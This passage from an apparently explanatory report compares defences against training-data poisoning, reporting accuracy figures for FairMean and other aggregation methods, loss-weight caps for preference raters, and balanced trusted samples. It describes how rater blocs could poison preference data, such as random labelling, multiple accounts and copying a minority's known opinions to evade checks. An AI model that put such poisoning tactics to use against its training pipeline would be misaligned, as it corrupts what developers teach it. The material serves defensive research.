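| Plain averaging | 54.6% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| Extra weight without a cap | 57.2% | 46.3% | 38.4% |
| Extra weight without a cap, extreme updates trimmed | 57.2% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
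| FairMean | 55.9% | 52.0% | 51.0% |

Trimming did very badly because the clients' images differed so much that honest updates also looked extreme. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that plain averaging can beat several robust methods under these conditions. FairMean beat the best competitor by only 1.2 and 0.4 points in the two attacks, but that competitor was a different method each time.

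Applied to raters, the cap would directly limit outsized influence. With κ at 1, ten raters with very high losses could count twice as much as each of ninety raters with very low losses. Their share of the total weight would rise from 10% to 18%, whether they were an honest minority or a bloc. The cap would also limit a bloc that labels at random to stall training. If κ and τ were both 1, each member of that bloc, with a loss of ln 2, would count only about 1.4 times as much as a rater with no loss.

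FairMean assumes that an attacker can change labels but otherwise follows the rules, including when calculating the loss that determines the client's weight. This is a strong assumption for clients that run their own software. It is more realistic for raters, who supply only labels while the developer calculates the losses. But the cap applies to each account, so a person with ten accounts would get ten times the capped weight.

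### A trusted sample of the minority

Some poisoning defences compare the training data with a small set of examples that the developer knows to be clean, usually between 10 and 1,000. If the developer draws 100 Waterbirds pictures at random for this set, there is about a 30% chance that it contains no waterbirds on land, and the defence may then flag all such pictures in the training data as poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest using a clean set with equal numbers from each group, so that it includes examples from the honest minority.

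For preference data, the developer could recruit verified members of a minority and compare their ratings with those of other accounts that claim to belong to it. If those accounts praise a response that the verified members reject, the developer has a reason to investigate. A bloc could still copy the minority's known opinions and lie only on questions that the verified members never answered, so the developer would have to choose unpredictably which questions the verified members answer. The developer also has to know which minority to recruit from, so this method can't be used for the unidentified groups that JTT and GEORGE are designed to help.
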